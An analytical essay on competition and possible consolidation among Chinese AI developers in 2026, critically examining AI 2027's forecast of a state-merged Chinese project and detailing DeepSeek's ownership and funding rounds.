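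A looser limit of ten points adds DeepSeek and probably Zhipu on the Chinese side and xAI on the US side, which makes six Chinese firms and four US ones. Meta is arguably a fifth US firm, since Arena's users ranked its Muse Wonder fourth overall in November.

China therefore has only one or two more firms near its own frontier than the United States has near its own. AI development in the United States is also competitive, if several laboratories trading the lead is a sign of competition. In November 2026 Anthropic replaced Google at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI had been close behind Anthropic a month earlier.

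However, the Chinese firms' models trail the best US ones. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the leading US model on the old index. It was 12 points behind on the new index a few days later, and 18 points behind by late November, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware blames scarcer chips and stronger US defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Competition could also contribute to the gap, since it divides the country's chips among many firms, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this effect from that of the chip shortage.

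### How they compete

Chinese AI firms compete on price. After DeepSeek undercut its rivals with its V2 model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97 per cent on 21 May, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free the same day.

The price war continued in late 2026. Tencent priced Hy4 at 6 yuan per million input tokens and 18 yuan per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then halved both prices until the end of the year. OhmyNews converts Tencent's full output price to about $2.50 and puts DeepSeek's at about $0.60. In December MiniMax priced M4's output at $3.10 per million tokens. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's calculation that this was 31 per cent below Qwen4-Max's price and 26 per cent below GLM-5.4's.

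Prices sometimes rise as well as fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that Moonshot was asking $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. Moonshot then charged $10 for K3.1 Pro. When K3 launched, an average task on the index cost $0.94 with K3, $0.32 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Since Moonshot could charge more than twenty times as much per task as DeepSeek, some customers evidently thought its model was better.

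Alibaba is trying to avoid direct comparison with rival models. OhmyNews reports that Alibaba sold the preview of Qwen4-Max only by monthly subscription, at 39 to 312 yuan, with discounts between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The subscription bundles the model with Alibaba's coding tool, office software and cloud service, and unused credit expires each month. Customers who have moved their work into such a bundle are less likely to leave when a rival's model scores slightly higher.

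The larger companies also pay people to use their apps. Before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan in giveaways through its Qwen app, while Tencent promised 1 billion and Baidu 500 million. Alibaba used the holiday season to get people to shop and order food through the chatbot. Start-ups cannot match this spending, which helps explain why they focus on model quality and foreign sales.

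Hiring is harder to measure, since most moves never become public. One public example is Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 and announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi to work on MiMo. Five months later, Xiaomi shared the open-weight lead. Crediting one person with that would be too simple, but experienced staff bring methods that never appear in a paper. Chinese firms also recruit abroad, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came back from the United States. Qian cautions against making much of such cases. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of those at US ones. Chinese firms are therefore competing mostly for one another's staff and for new graduates.

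Chinese AI firms often release products at about the same time. Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 DeepSeek opened a test version of its V4-Flash service to the public, while MiniMax and ByteDance released video models. DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba all had launches in the first half of November. Alibaba published the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model the day after M4 came out. Firms may time launches to draw attention away from a rival's, or they may release so often that dates coincide. 观察者网's *8周推出5个AI模型，“不止一家在突破，中国开始拥有可复制的生产系统* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, counted five notable Chinese models in eight weeks that summer.

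In its publicity for M4, MiniMax compared the model with one from a Chinese competitor, Moonshot. It claimed that M4 on a Huawei chip handled three times as much text as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The choice of comparison is good evidence that MiniMax sees Moonshot as a rival it has to beat. The test is a poor way to compare the chips, because they ran different models and the Kimi figures came from an outside research firm.

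### What rivals learn from each other

These firms also learn a great deal from one another. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how many layers it has and how they connect, and the developers explain their design choices in a technical report. The next firm can start from a design that already works and spend its computing power on improving it.

Moonshot and Zhipu have both built on DeepSeek's work without needing to merge with it or ask permission. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which have layers made of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 sub-networks in each such layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. Zhipu later built GLM-5 with a DeepSeek method that reduces the computation needed for attention, the step in which a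 model relates each token to earlier ones.

M4 may spread in the same way. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token it has already processed in high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. According to Mediasat, MiniMax's report describes a new form of attention that cuts this store to a quarter of its size, and a technique for moving most of the remainder to ordinary solid-state drives. Every Chinese laboratory short of memory has reason to try both. According to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. This spares other firms from each having to solve the same engineering problem.

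Firms still keep much of what makes a model good private, and rarely publish their training data or full training code. Qian writes that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data, and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers from their data. Some models also stay closed. Alibaba said in August 2026 that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series, but three months later it previewed Qwen4-Max without weights, a parameter count or test scores. MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights after safety reviews, but will offer a version with stronger cybersecurity skills only to approved research institutions.

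Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much difference the work that firms keep private makes. Moonshot published K3's weights in the summer, so any rival could have trained it further. Moonshot's own further training produced K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the old index, up from K3's 44. The two scores come from slightly different editions of that index, but 11 points is far more than the gap between the three leading firms in September. Competitors could start from the same weights but did not reach that score first, presumably because they lacked Moonshot's data and methods for the later stage of training, or the chips to use them.

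That later stage is becoming more important. Qian cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power will grow from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. MiniMax wants one form of it, reinforcement learning, to take up half of its own computing power. If other Chinese firms make the same shift, published weights will convey less of what a rival needs. Open publication lets firms share designs and some of their training skill, but not their chips, so it is only a partial substitute for a merged project.

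Open release is also voluntary. Laboratory leaders told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin in July 2026 that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. A firm that opens its weights to attract foreign developers can stop once it has enough, and Beijing has its own reasons for considering limits on open release.

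### Fewer models, but not one project

Graylin, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, writes that the number of models on show had "fallen dramatically" from more than 100 a year earlier. He concludes that consolidation is well advanced, though regional champions remain. This is one attendee's impression, he gives no figure for 2026, and firms may have many reasons not to exhibit at a trade fair. A trend towards consolidation is still believable because other evidence agrees with it.

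By March 2024 Alibaba had invested in five language-model start-ups: Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI. The first three were still among China's leaders in late 2026. Baichuan made some of the best Chinese models of mid-2023, and 01.AI's Yi-34B topped an international ranking of open models that November, but neither firm is in the 2026 comparisons. Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder, said in January 2025 that the firm would stop trying to train the very largest models, which had become too expensive for a company of its size.

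The analysts in the Bloomberg report described a "death zone" for any developer with neither frontier technology nor exceptionally low prices. MiniMax came close to it. According to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026), its shares had fallen by more than 90 per cent before it released its M4 model, then rose by as much as 48 per cent in one day when early testers liked the model.

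A market shake-out and a state consolidation both leave fewer firms, so counting firms is not enough to distinguish them. In a shake-out, developers give up because they run out of money, customers or chips, their staff move to several different competitors, and the survivors keep competing. In a state consolidation, an authority decides which firms absorb which, and the survivors stop training rival models. China in 2026 looks much more like a shake-out. Nine of the ten firms profiled above, all except StepFun, released a new model between July and early December and sold it in competition with the others.

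The state still affects which firms survive, through local subsidies and model registration. The chip shortage comes largely from US policy rather than ordinary market forces. This could fairly be called a shake-out under political conditions, but nobody has produced evidence that officials chose the survivors.

Counts of AI companies are almost useless for following this process. The industry ministry, MIIT, says that China has more than 6,600 of them. The ten firms above would be about one in 660, and most of the rest make chips, sensors or robots, or build applications on someone else's model. ABC Color reports that the authorities had registered 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, 12 per cent more than two months earlier. The number of services was rising while the number of serious model developers was falling. Both trends make sense, because a new company has little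 reason to train its own model when it can download a good one for free and build a service on it.

The shake-out helps the government if it wants a single champion, because merging six developers would be easier than merging a hundred. But the remaining six have revenue, foreign customers and in some cases shareholders in Hong Kong, and each has recently had reason to think it could win, so they may resist a merger.

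## AI 2027's forecast of a merged Chinese project

The merger in AI 2027 starts in mid-2026 and takes about a year to bring the best researchers into one organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Most of the Chinese storyline comes in the first half. The footnotes contain many of the numbers and several qualifications that change what the main text seems to claim.

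AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part is based on trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The merger begins in this period, but those trends are no basis for predicting when a Party leader will decide to nationalise an industry, so the forecast of a merger is a political guess.

### A late awakening

AI 2027 starts with several strong Chinese firms. In a footnote, it names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among those with serious AGI projects, and explains that it uses a fictional firm, DeepCent, to avoid singling one out. DeepCent does impressive work with few chips and is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional US leader.

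AI 2027 attributes China's shortage of compute to US export controls and a lack of government support. In its scenario, the General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing. In mid-2026, hawks in the Party convince him that he can no longer ignore the AGI race, and he commits to the big AI push he had tried to avoid.

This is an odd description of a government that had made AI a national goal nine years earlier. It is easier to defend if "support" means paying for the largest training runs, since much of the state's effort went into applications and local industry. AI 2027 also acknowledges that the Party was already trying hard to speed up its chip industry.

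### From shared ideas to one collective

The General Secretary first makes the companies share information. Initially they share only ideas, because they are busy finishing work already running on their machines. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres. One might train a new model while another generates artificial training data and a third runs experiments. The best researchers then form a collective led by DeepCent and share their algorithms, data sets and compute.

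In AI 2027, the Chinese government creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. It houses a huge data centre for DeepCent, along with secure offices and homes where the researchers will eventually move. More than 80 per cent of China's new AI chips go there from mid-2026, and the share passes 90 per cent by the end of the year. The site has enough electricity for what would be the world's largest single cluster, but it won't have enough chips to use all that power for at least a year.

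AI 2027 forecasts that almost half of China's AI compute will be "working for" the collective by mid-2026. The project is not yet merged at that date, because the companies share only ideas and still run their own jobs. The figure probably refers to chips that belong to firms in the collective, and DeepCent gains real control over them only later.

*AI 2027* calls all this nationalisation, but its passages on 2026 don't say whether the state buys out the shareholders, which ministry takes charge, whether Alibaba can keep selling its own models, or whether Chinese firms go on publishing their weights. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and here it could mean anything from compulsory sharing of models to a state buyout.

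In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, and DeepCent starts using it to speed up its research. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut the CDZ off from outside networks. The merger therefore gives China a secure place to run a stolen model and more chips in one project.

### How much compute the merger brings together

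AI 2027 measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance. It forecasts that China will have 3 million in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. That is 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of 25 million. Of the 1.5 million China adds that year, 800,000 come from Chinese-made Huawei chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports.

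If the collective pools half of the 3 million, it has 1.5 million, or 6 per cent of the world's compute. If six firms instead split the whole 3 million equally, each has 500,000, or 2 per cent. The equal split is only an illustration, but *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on chips, gives a similar figure. It estimates that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together owned 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, an average of a little over 2 per cent each.

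The difference matters most for a large training run. Dean puts the training of Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of early 2026, at 4 × 10²⁷ operations. At 30 per cent of their top speed, the collective's 1.5 million chips could do this in about 103 days, while one of the six firms would need about 309 days even if it used every chip it owned. By then its competitors would probably have moved on to a better model.

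The storyline gives two more sets of figures for 2027. The table's national totals for that year are calculated by dividing the compute in the CDZ by its stated share of the total.

| Date in the scenario | China's total, in H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Compute in the CDZ | Leading US firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | 12% | Site just created | – |
| February 2027 | 5 million | – | 2 million (40% of China's total) | Twice DeepCent's compute |
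| August 2027 | 8.3 million | 10% | 5 million (60% of China's total) | 20% of world compute |

In August 2027, DeepCent uses another 15 per cent of China's compute outside the CDZ, for less important work. That gives it 75 per cent of the national total, or 7.5 per cent of the world's compute. OpenBrain has about 2.7 times as much. Without a merger, if six Chinese firms split the country's compute equally, each would have 1.7 per cent of the world's total, and OpenBrain would have twelve times as much as each firm.

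AI 2027 is inconsistent about how complete the merger is. In the main text for August 2027, "almost all" of China's compute works for DeepCent, but the shares in the footnote add up to only three quarters. The text for the same month compares OpenBrain with "DeepCent's 10%", which is the whole country's share. On the website's summary page, all new chips go to the CDZ, which has 10 per cent of the world's compute, about as much as a top US laboratory. In the full scenario, the CDZ has only 6 per cent even in August 2027.

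The February figure of 40 per cent also looks too high. China's total grows by 2 million chips between mid-2026 and February 2027, so sending 80 per cent of the new chips to the CDZ would put 1.6 million there, about a third of the national total. AI 2027 seems to have counted chips that China acquired from early 2026, months before the site existed. The error is small, but it makes the merger look faster than the forecast's assumptions allow.

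A larger uncertainty is how much of China's compute was already going towards AGI. Dean estimates the share in late 2024 at 20 per cent in one passage but implies 40 per cent in another. He expects it to reach 90 per cent by the end of 2027. If the lower starting figure is right, Beijing would have to redirect far more compute from ordinary business.

### Why a country short of chips might pool them

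AI Futures Project's follow-up, *Why America Wins*, explains the reasoning behind the merger. The team argues that success in AI depends on how much compute a single project has, so a country's total matters little if many firms share it. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. But Google had only about 15 per cent and OpenAI between 5 and 10, while DeepSeek had "barely" 1 per cent. If China put 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project, that project could compete with the leading US firm even though China had only a fifth of America's total.

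This can be a good reason to merge firms in China but not in the United States. Suppose that a laboratory needs 5 per cent of the world's compute to stay at the frontier. Five US firms that shared 70 per cent equally would have 14 per cent each, so all of them could stay there. Six Chinese firms with 2 per cent each could not, but a merged project with half their total, or 6 per cent, could.

The conclusion depends on the 5 per cent threshold, which is invented for this example. If 1 per cent were enough, the merger would replace six contenders with one. If 10 per cent were needed, the merged project would still be too small in mid-2026. Nobody knows the real threshold, and it probably changes as developers find more efficient methods or start larger training runs.

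RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests the threshold is fairly low. Even US companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China can develop competitive models with less compute overall. According to RAND, a compute shortage does more harm by limiting how widely a country can deploy AI, how many approaches its researchers can try, and how many leading companies it can support. A merger would ease none of these limits and would probably further reduce the number of approaches and leading companies.

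The AI Futures Project bases its forecast of a merger on what it expects to happen once AI systems do most AI research. It estimates that having a thousand times as many top researchers would speed up progress only 25 times, because they would all need chips to test their ideas. Dean expects the leading US company to raise the share of its compute used for research experiments from 6 per cent in 2026 to 35 per cent in late 2027. Under these conditions, a project with three times the chips can run three times as many experiments, and each improvement speeds up the next. A merger makes much more sense to someone who expects this than to someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy.

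A merger would also avoid some duplicated work. Dean assumes that the leading US firm spends 40 per cent of its compute on training in 2026. If six equal Chinese firms did the same, and five of the six training efforts were redundant, merging the firms would free a third of their compute. The real saving would be smaller, because competing models are never exact copies and Chinese firms already reuse each other's published designs and weights. Most of the remaining saving would come from sharing the data and training methods that firms keep private, which they could do without moving their researchers to one site.

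### What could go wrong with it

Adding up H100-equivalents makes China's chips look more interchangeable than they are. AI 2027 counts a smuggled GB300 as 7.5 H100s, a Huawei 910C as 0.4 and an average legally imported chip as 0.25. In a typical training run, fast chips have to wait for results from slow ones unless engineers divide the work very carefully. Combining several firms' machines would produce a more uneven mix of chips than most of the firms have now.

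AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote to its February 2027 section that DeepCent has to use more chips of lower average quality, and that the different types are hard to connect and need more complicated software that fails more often. In the scenario, the stolen Agent-2 then solves most of these problems within about a month. A real merged project would have to rely on its own engineers, at least until AI was good enough to take over that work.

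Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that China's home-made chips are spread across many developers and have a high defect rate, both of which make large-scale training harder. A merger could bring the chips together but wouldn't fix the defects. Dividing tasks between campuses, as in the scenario, is a better solution, because one site can generate training data on Huawei chips while another trains a model on Nvidia chips. The sites don't have to work as a single machine, so China could pool much of its compute without linking all its chips.

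The merged project would also lose the competition that had worked well for Chinese AI. In reality, the lead among Chinese firms changed so often that Beijing could easily have given everyone's chips to a firm that a rival overtook within months. This problem hardly arises in AI 2027, because DeepCent is already the obvious company to back. A collective could keep several teams working on different ideas, but its managers would have to decide which team got the chips, and a team they turned down could no longer prove them wrong by releasing its own model.

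In the scenario, the US President's advisers raise a similar objection in February 2027, warning that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he holds off. Nobody in Beijing makes that argument in the passage on mid-2026, although Chinese officials have as much reason to worry. AI 2027 may assume that the compute shortage outweighs this risk in China, or that Party officials would find the argument less persuasive. Either is plausible, but the scenario should have made the case, because the difference between the two countries' policies depends on it.

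The CDZ could also drive away the researchers it needs. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project argues that too much security slows research, and that many researchers would quit if they were isolated on a military base without their phones. The life planned for researchers at Tianwan sounds similar. Chinese researchers might find it harder to refuse than US researchers would, but they could still do mediocre work if they were unable to quit.

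The effects on other businesses are easier to estimate. In mid-2026, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents are outside the collective, and recommendation systems and similar services use much of that compute. By August 2027, the quarter of the country's compute that DeepCent does not use comes to about 2.1 million. The supply for the rest of the economy has therefore grown by about 40 per cent, while the country's total has nearly tripled. Alibaba could still run its shops, but it would struggle to expand a cloud service against foreign competitors that could buy as many chips as they could afford. The same policy might put a start-up out of business if it relies on selling access to its models.

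The drawbacks would be smaller if the government left the companies in place and only made them share models and research. This would avoid much of the duplicated effort and let the firms keep their customers, but it would not create the single large project that the AI Futures Project's compute argument depends on. In AI 2027's scenario, China passes through this arrangement in late 2026, and a cautious government might well stop there.

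### How firmly the authors expected it

The AI Futures Project seems less committed to the merger than the scenario suggests. In the scenario, China centralises almost all of its compute, and does so quickly, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027. *Why America Wins* lists both the extent and the speed among its "conservative assumptions", meaning assumptions that favour China. The team wanted to show that the United States would stay ahead even if China pooled its chips well and the United States barely pooled its own. The team says America's lead would grow if China centralised less or later.

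Someone who reads only the scenario would think AI 2027 predicts that DeepCent will absorb the Chinese industry. The follow-up suggests that AI 2027 gives China something close to the most effective policy it could realistically adopt, to test whether it would be enough. These readings are compatible, since a merger can be both a best guess and a generous assumption.

The date was also uncertain from the start. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, has China "wake up" in early 2027, around the same time as the US government. The scenario puts it in mid-2026. Alexander also suggested treating the whole timeline as an 80th-percentile fast case, because several authors expected slower progress.

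AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The grading covered only 2025, so it did not assess the merger, which starts in mid-2026 in the scenario. At the same rate, the 15 months from the scenario's publication to mid-2026 would become about 23, moving the start of the merger to around March 2027. This adjustment would improve the forecast if AI progress triggered the General Secretary's decision. But a new export ban or a crisis over Taiwan could as easily prompt it, and the pace of AI progress would then be of little use in predicting the date.

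The team has published little about the merger since. None of the posts listed on the AI Futures Project's blog from June 2025 to January 2026 mentions it in the title. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander put the compute gap at about ten to one and growing, up from five to one in *Why America Wins*. A wider gap gives China more reason to pool its chips, but makes it less likely that pooling would be enough. If the United States had 75 per cent of the world's compute and China 7.5, a project with two thirds of China's share would have 5 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading US firm.

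Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2040, moves away from racing. Its central proposal, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, is that the United States and China should be very open with each other about their AI research. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team presents this as a recommendation, and that individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. AI 2040 therefore does not replace the DeepCent forecast, and its authors could favour such an agreement while still expecting Beijing to merge its firms.

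### Critics and Chinese readers

Some critics thought *AI 2027* underestimated China's ability to make chips. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* complains that Dean's section on chip production "basically completely ignores China". CloudMatrix links 384 Huawei processors, and the post argues that such systems could rival Nvidia's within one to three years if cost were ignored. The complaint is fair about that section, which concentrates on Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, but too harsh on the forecast as a whole. Dean includes Chinese production when he divides up the world's compute, and the scenario counts 2 million new Huawei chips.

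Better Huawei systems could make a merger either more or less likely. A country with plenty of its own chips has less reason to pool them, because several firms could each have enough to train a frontier model. But a large supply of identical Huawei machines would remove one of the main technical obstacles to a merged project. *Why America Wins* estimated that CloudMatrix needed about twice as much chip and memory material as Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance. If that is right, the chip shortage would continue for some time.

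*AI 2027 Response* objects that the scenario reduces the race to OpenBrain against DeepCent. It argues that other large US developers, such as Anthropic and Meta, would probably remain important and use their political influence to complicate nationalisation. Alibaba and Tencent would also have reasons to object to a merger, but they are much less able to oppose the government in public. They could still slow a merger by withholding good staff or private data, which officials might find hard to detect.

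China specialists raised a more basic objection. In April 2025, a debate held by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, favoured the view that China had no AGI "Manhattan Project", meaning a concentrated state effort like the one that built the first atomic bomb. Instead, private companies drove development, and officials cared mainly about practical uses of AI. This describes early 2025 well, but it is compatible with AI 2027, in which the General Secretary changes his mind a year later. ChinaTalk also warned that its assessment could change. The specialists and AI 2027 disagree about how likely such a change was, and AI 2027 offers little evidence for it beyond China's shortage of compute.

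*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, the source for the account of the ChinaTalk debate, examined nine Chinese-language items, mostly from the first few days after AI 2027 was published. Many omitted or toned down the parts about China, DeepCent and the race with the United States. The most prominent was an article on the mainstream news platforms Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline jumped from early to late 2026, omitting the mid-2026 entry in which the merger begins. It also omitted the theft of Agent-2.

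Liu Pangpang, a blogger on Tencent News, kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, but joked that the country had woken up ahead of schedule. Another blogger, Liu Wei, did write about the merger, calling China by the nickname "East Big". He mistook DeepCent for a new company founded in mid-2026, when in the scenario it is an existing firm around which the government gathers the others. The most faithful summary called AI 2027 a science-fiction article and had 24 views two weeks later.

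The largest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast drew more than 155,000 views. Many commenters thought the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected it was meant to influence US policy. Others took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions. They argued about US chip controls, open and closed models, and whether AGI could arrive so soon.

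These omissions probably came from cautious writers and editors. The AI 2027 website stayed accessible in China without special software, even though it describes a possible coup against the Party, and most of the posts had few readers. The coverage study suggests watching for censors to start blocking such foreign forecasts and enforcing an official line, which might happen if the leadership began to treat AGI as a matter of national security. This signal is reasonable to monitor but weak, because censors could block a story about a coup without caring about AGI, and a government planning a merger might leave the website alone to avoid drawing attention to it.

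## Who owns and funds the leading firms

Founders, stock-market investors and rival technology companies own most of China's leading AI developers, so the state would have to deal with these owners to merge the firms. AI 2027 leaves open whether the Chinese government buys the companies it merges.

Start-ups need outside investors more than the large internet companies do. DeepSeek, a start-up, took no outside money until 2026, but it then raised more than 150 billion yuan in about six months, some of it from the state.

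### DeepSeek's first outside investors

For three years DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company from his own wealth and his hedge fund. Accounts differ on why he then sought outside investment. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, relays a report that Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April convinced him that DeepSeek needed far more data and compute. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) reports that rivals were hiring away his researchers and he wanted to offer staff shares in the company. Both accounts may be true, and neither involves a request from the government.

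DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, first secured his own position by raising his direct stake in the company from 1 to 34 per cent in April. He held all the votes, including those he controlled through a partnership, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

In May, the press expected the state to lead DeepSeek's funding round. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* relayed a Financial Times report that the Big Fund, the central government's main investor in semiconductors, was in talks to lead it at a valuation of $45 billion. Tech Times instead named the National AI Fund, an $8.8 billion state-backed fund set up in early 2025, as the leader. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote as if the government had already invested.

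The round turned out differently, with Liang himself the largest investor at about 20 billion of roughly 50 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The company was worth about 400 billion yuan after the investment. *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (etnet, 2026) cites a record from Qichacha, a company database, that lists the National AI Fund among the investors but not the Big Fund.

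If everyone bought ordinary shares at the same price, 50 billion yuan would buy 12.5 per cent of a company worth 400 billion yuan. Liang would buy 5 per cent, and the outside investors would together hold 7.5 per cent.

The outside investors may have received a slightly larger stake. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports that a fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 351 billion yuan. At that price, 30 billion yuan would buy about 8.5 per cent. The filing did not specify the rights attached to the shares, so other investors may have paid a different price.

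DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum that Chinese companies record and divide among their owners, rose from 15 million yuan in April to 16.4 million before the second round. The increase is 8.8 per cent of the new total. That is close to the share the outsiders' money would have bought at the lower valuation, which suggests that Liang received almost no new shares for his 20 billion. He may have put in money without taking new shares, but the records don't confirm this, partly because estimates of his earlier stake range from 84 to nearly 90 per cent.

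The state's known share of DeepSeek's first funding round was small. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣* reports that the National AI Fund invested about 1 billion yuan, citing The Information, whose sources were people familiar with the deal. That was 2 per cent of the round and would buy 0.25 to 0.3 per cent of DeepSeek. It was also less than 2 per cent of the fund's own money, so the fund was not concentrating its investment on DeepSeek as a single champion. Asia Society's description of DeepSeek as partly state-owned, made after the July conference in Shanghai, was literally true but suggested a much larger stake.

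The National AI Fund got better terms than any other outside investor. The others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed, with no votes, no expected board seats and a five-year ban on selling. In return, they got early access to financial information and priority in later rounds. The National AI Fund invested directly, kept its votes and was exempt from the ban. Its 0.3 per cent stake is too small to outvote Liang, but the exception shows that he would not, or could not, treat the central government's fund like an ordinary investor.

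### The second round

State investors played a larger part in the autumn. DeepSeek had planned to raise up to 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026), the round doubled within half a month at the same valuation, with existing shareholders providing about half the money. DeepSeek ultimately raised about 105.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* similarly describes a round of nearly $16 billion, with investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

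Company records made DeepSeek's outside investors public in November. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that 31 outside investors now own 17.265 per cent of the company through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan. They include the state telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, and two state-backed financial firms, CITIC Securities and China International Capital Corporation. According to *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026), Tencent and the battery maker CATL each hold 9.57 per cent of the partnership, and China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold 7.65 per cent. China Mobile therefore indirectly owns about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek, for which it would have paid about 8 billion yuan.

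State investors supplied more than a fifth of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts their share of the round at 27 per cent. These figures imply that state investors bought between 3.5 and 4.7 per cent of the company.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
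|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | 351 to 400 billion yuan | 605 to 616 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (10 billion each) |
| Known state share of the money | About 2% | More than 20%, possibly 27% |
| Votes for outside investors | National AI Fund only | None for investors in the partnership |

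The state's financial interest is probably larger than the table shows, because private investment funds in China often manage state money. A fund such as IDG Capital or Monolith may count as private in the table even if a city government supplied some of its capital. DeepSeek checked who was behind each fund in its first funding round, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*, so it knows more about this than the public does.

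China Mobile gains if DeepSeek's value rises but has no vote on what the company does. It invested through Hangzhou Chengyan, a limited partnership, in which the general partner makes the decisions and the other partners share in the profits. The general partner is a company in which Liang owns 99 per cent. DeepSeek barely negotiated the terms and gave investors only limited information, and some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials run DeepSeek through their shares.

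Liang's own stake fell from 81.65 per cent in June to 67.4 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). That is still just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for a merger. With the partnership's 17.3 per cent, he controls about 85 per cent of the votes, so formally nobody can merge DeepSeek with another company unless he agrees. A government could still put pressure on him, but it would be using its power over a person or a business rather than its rights as a shareholder.

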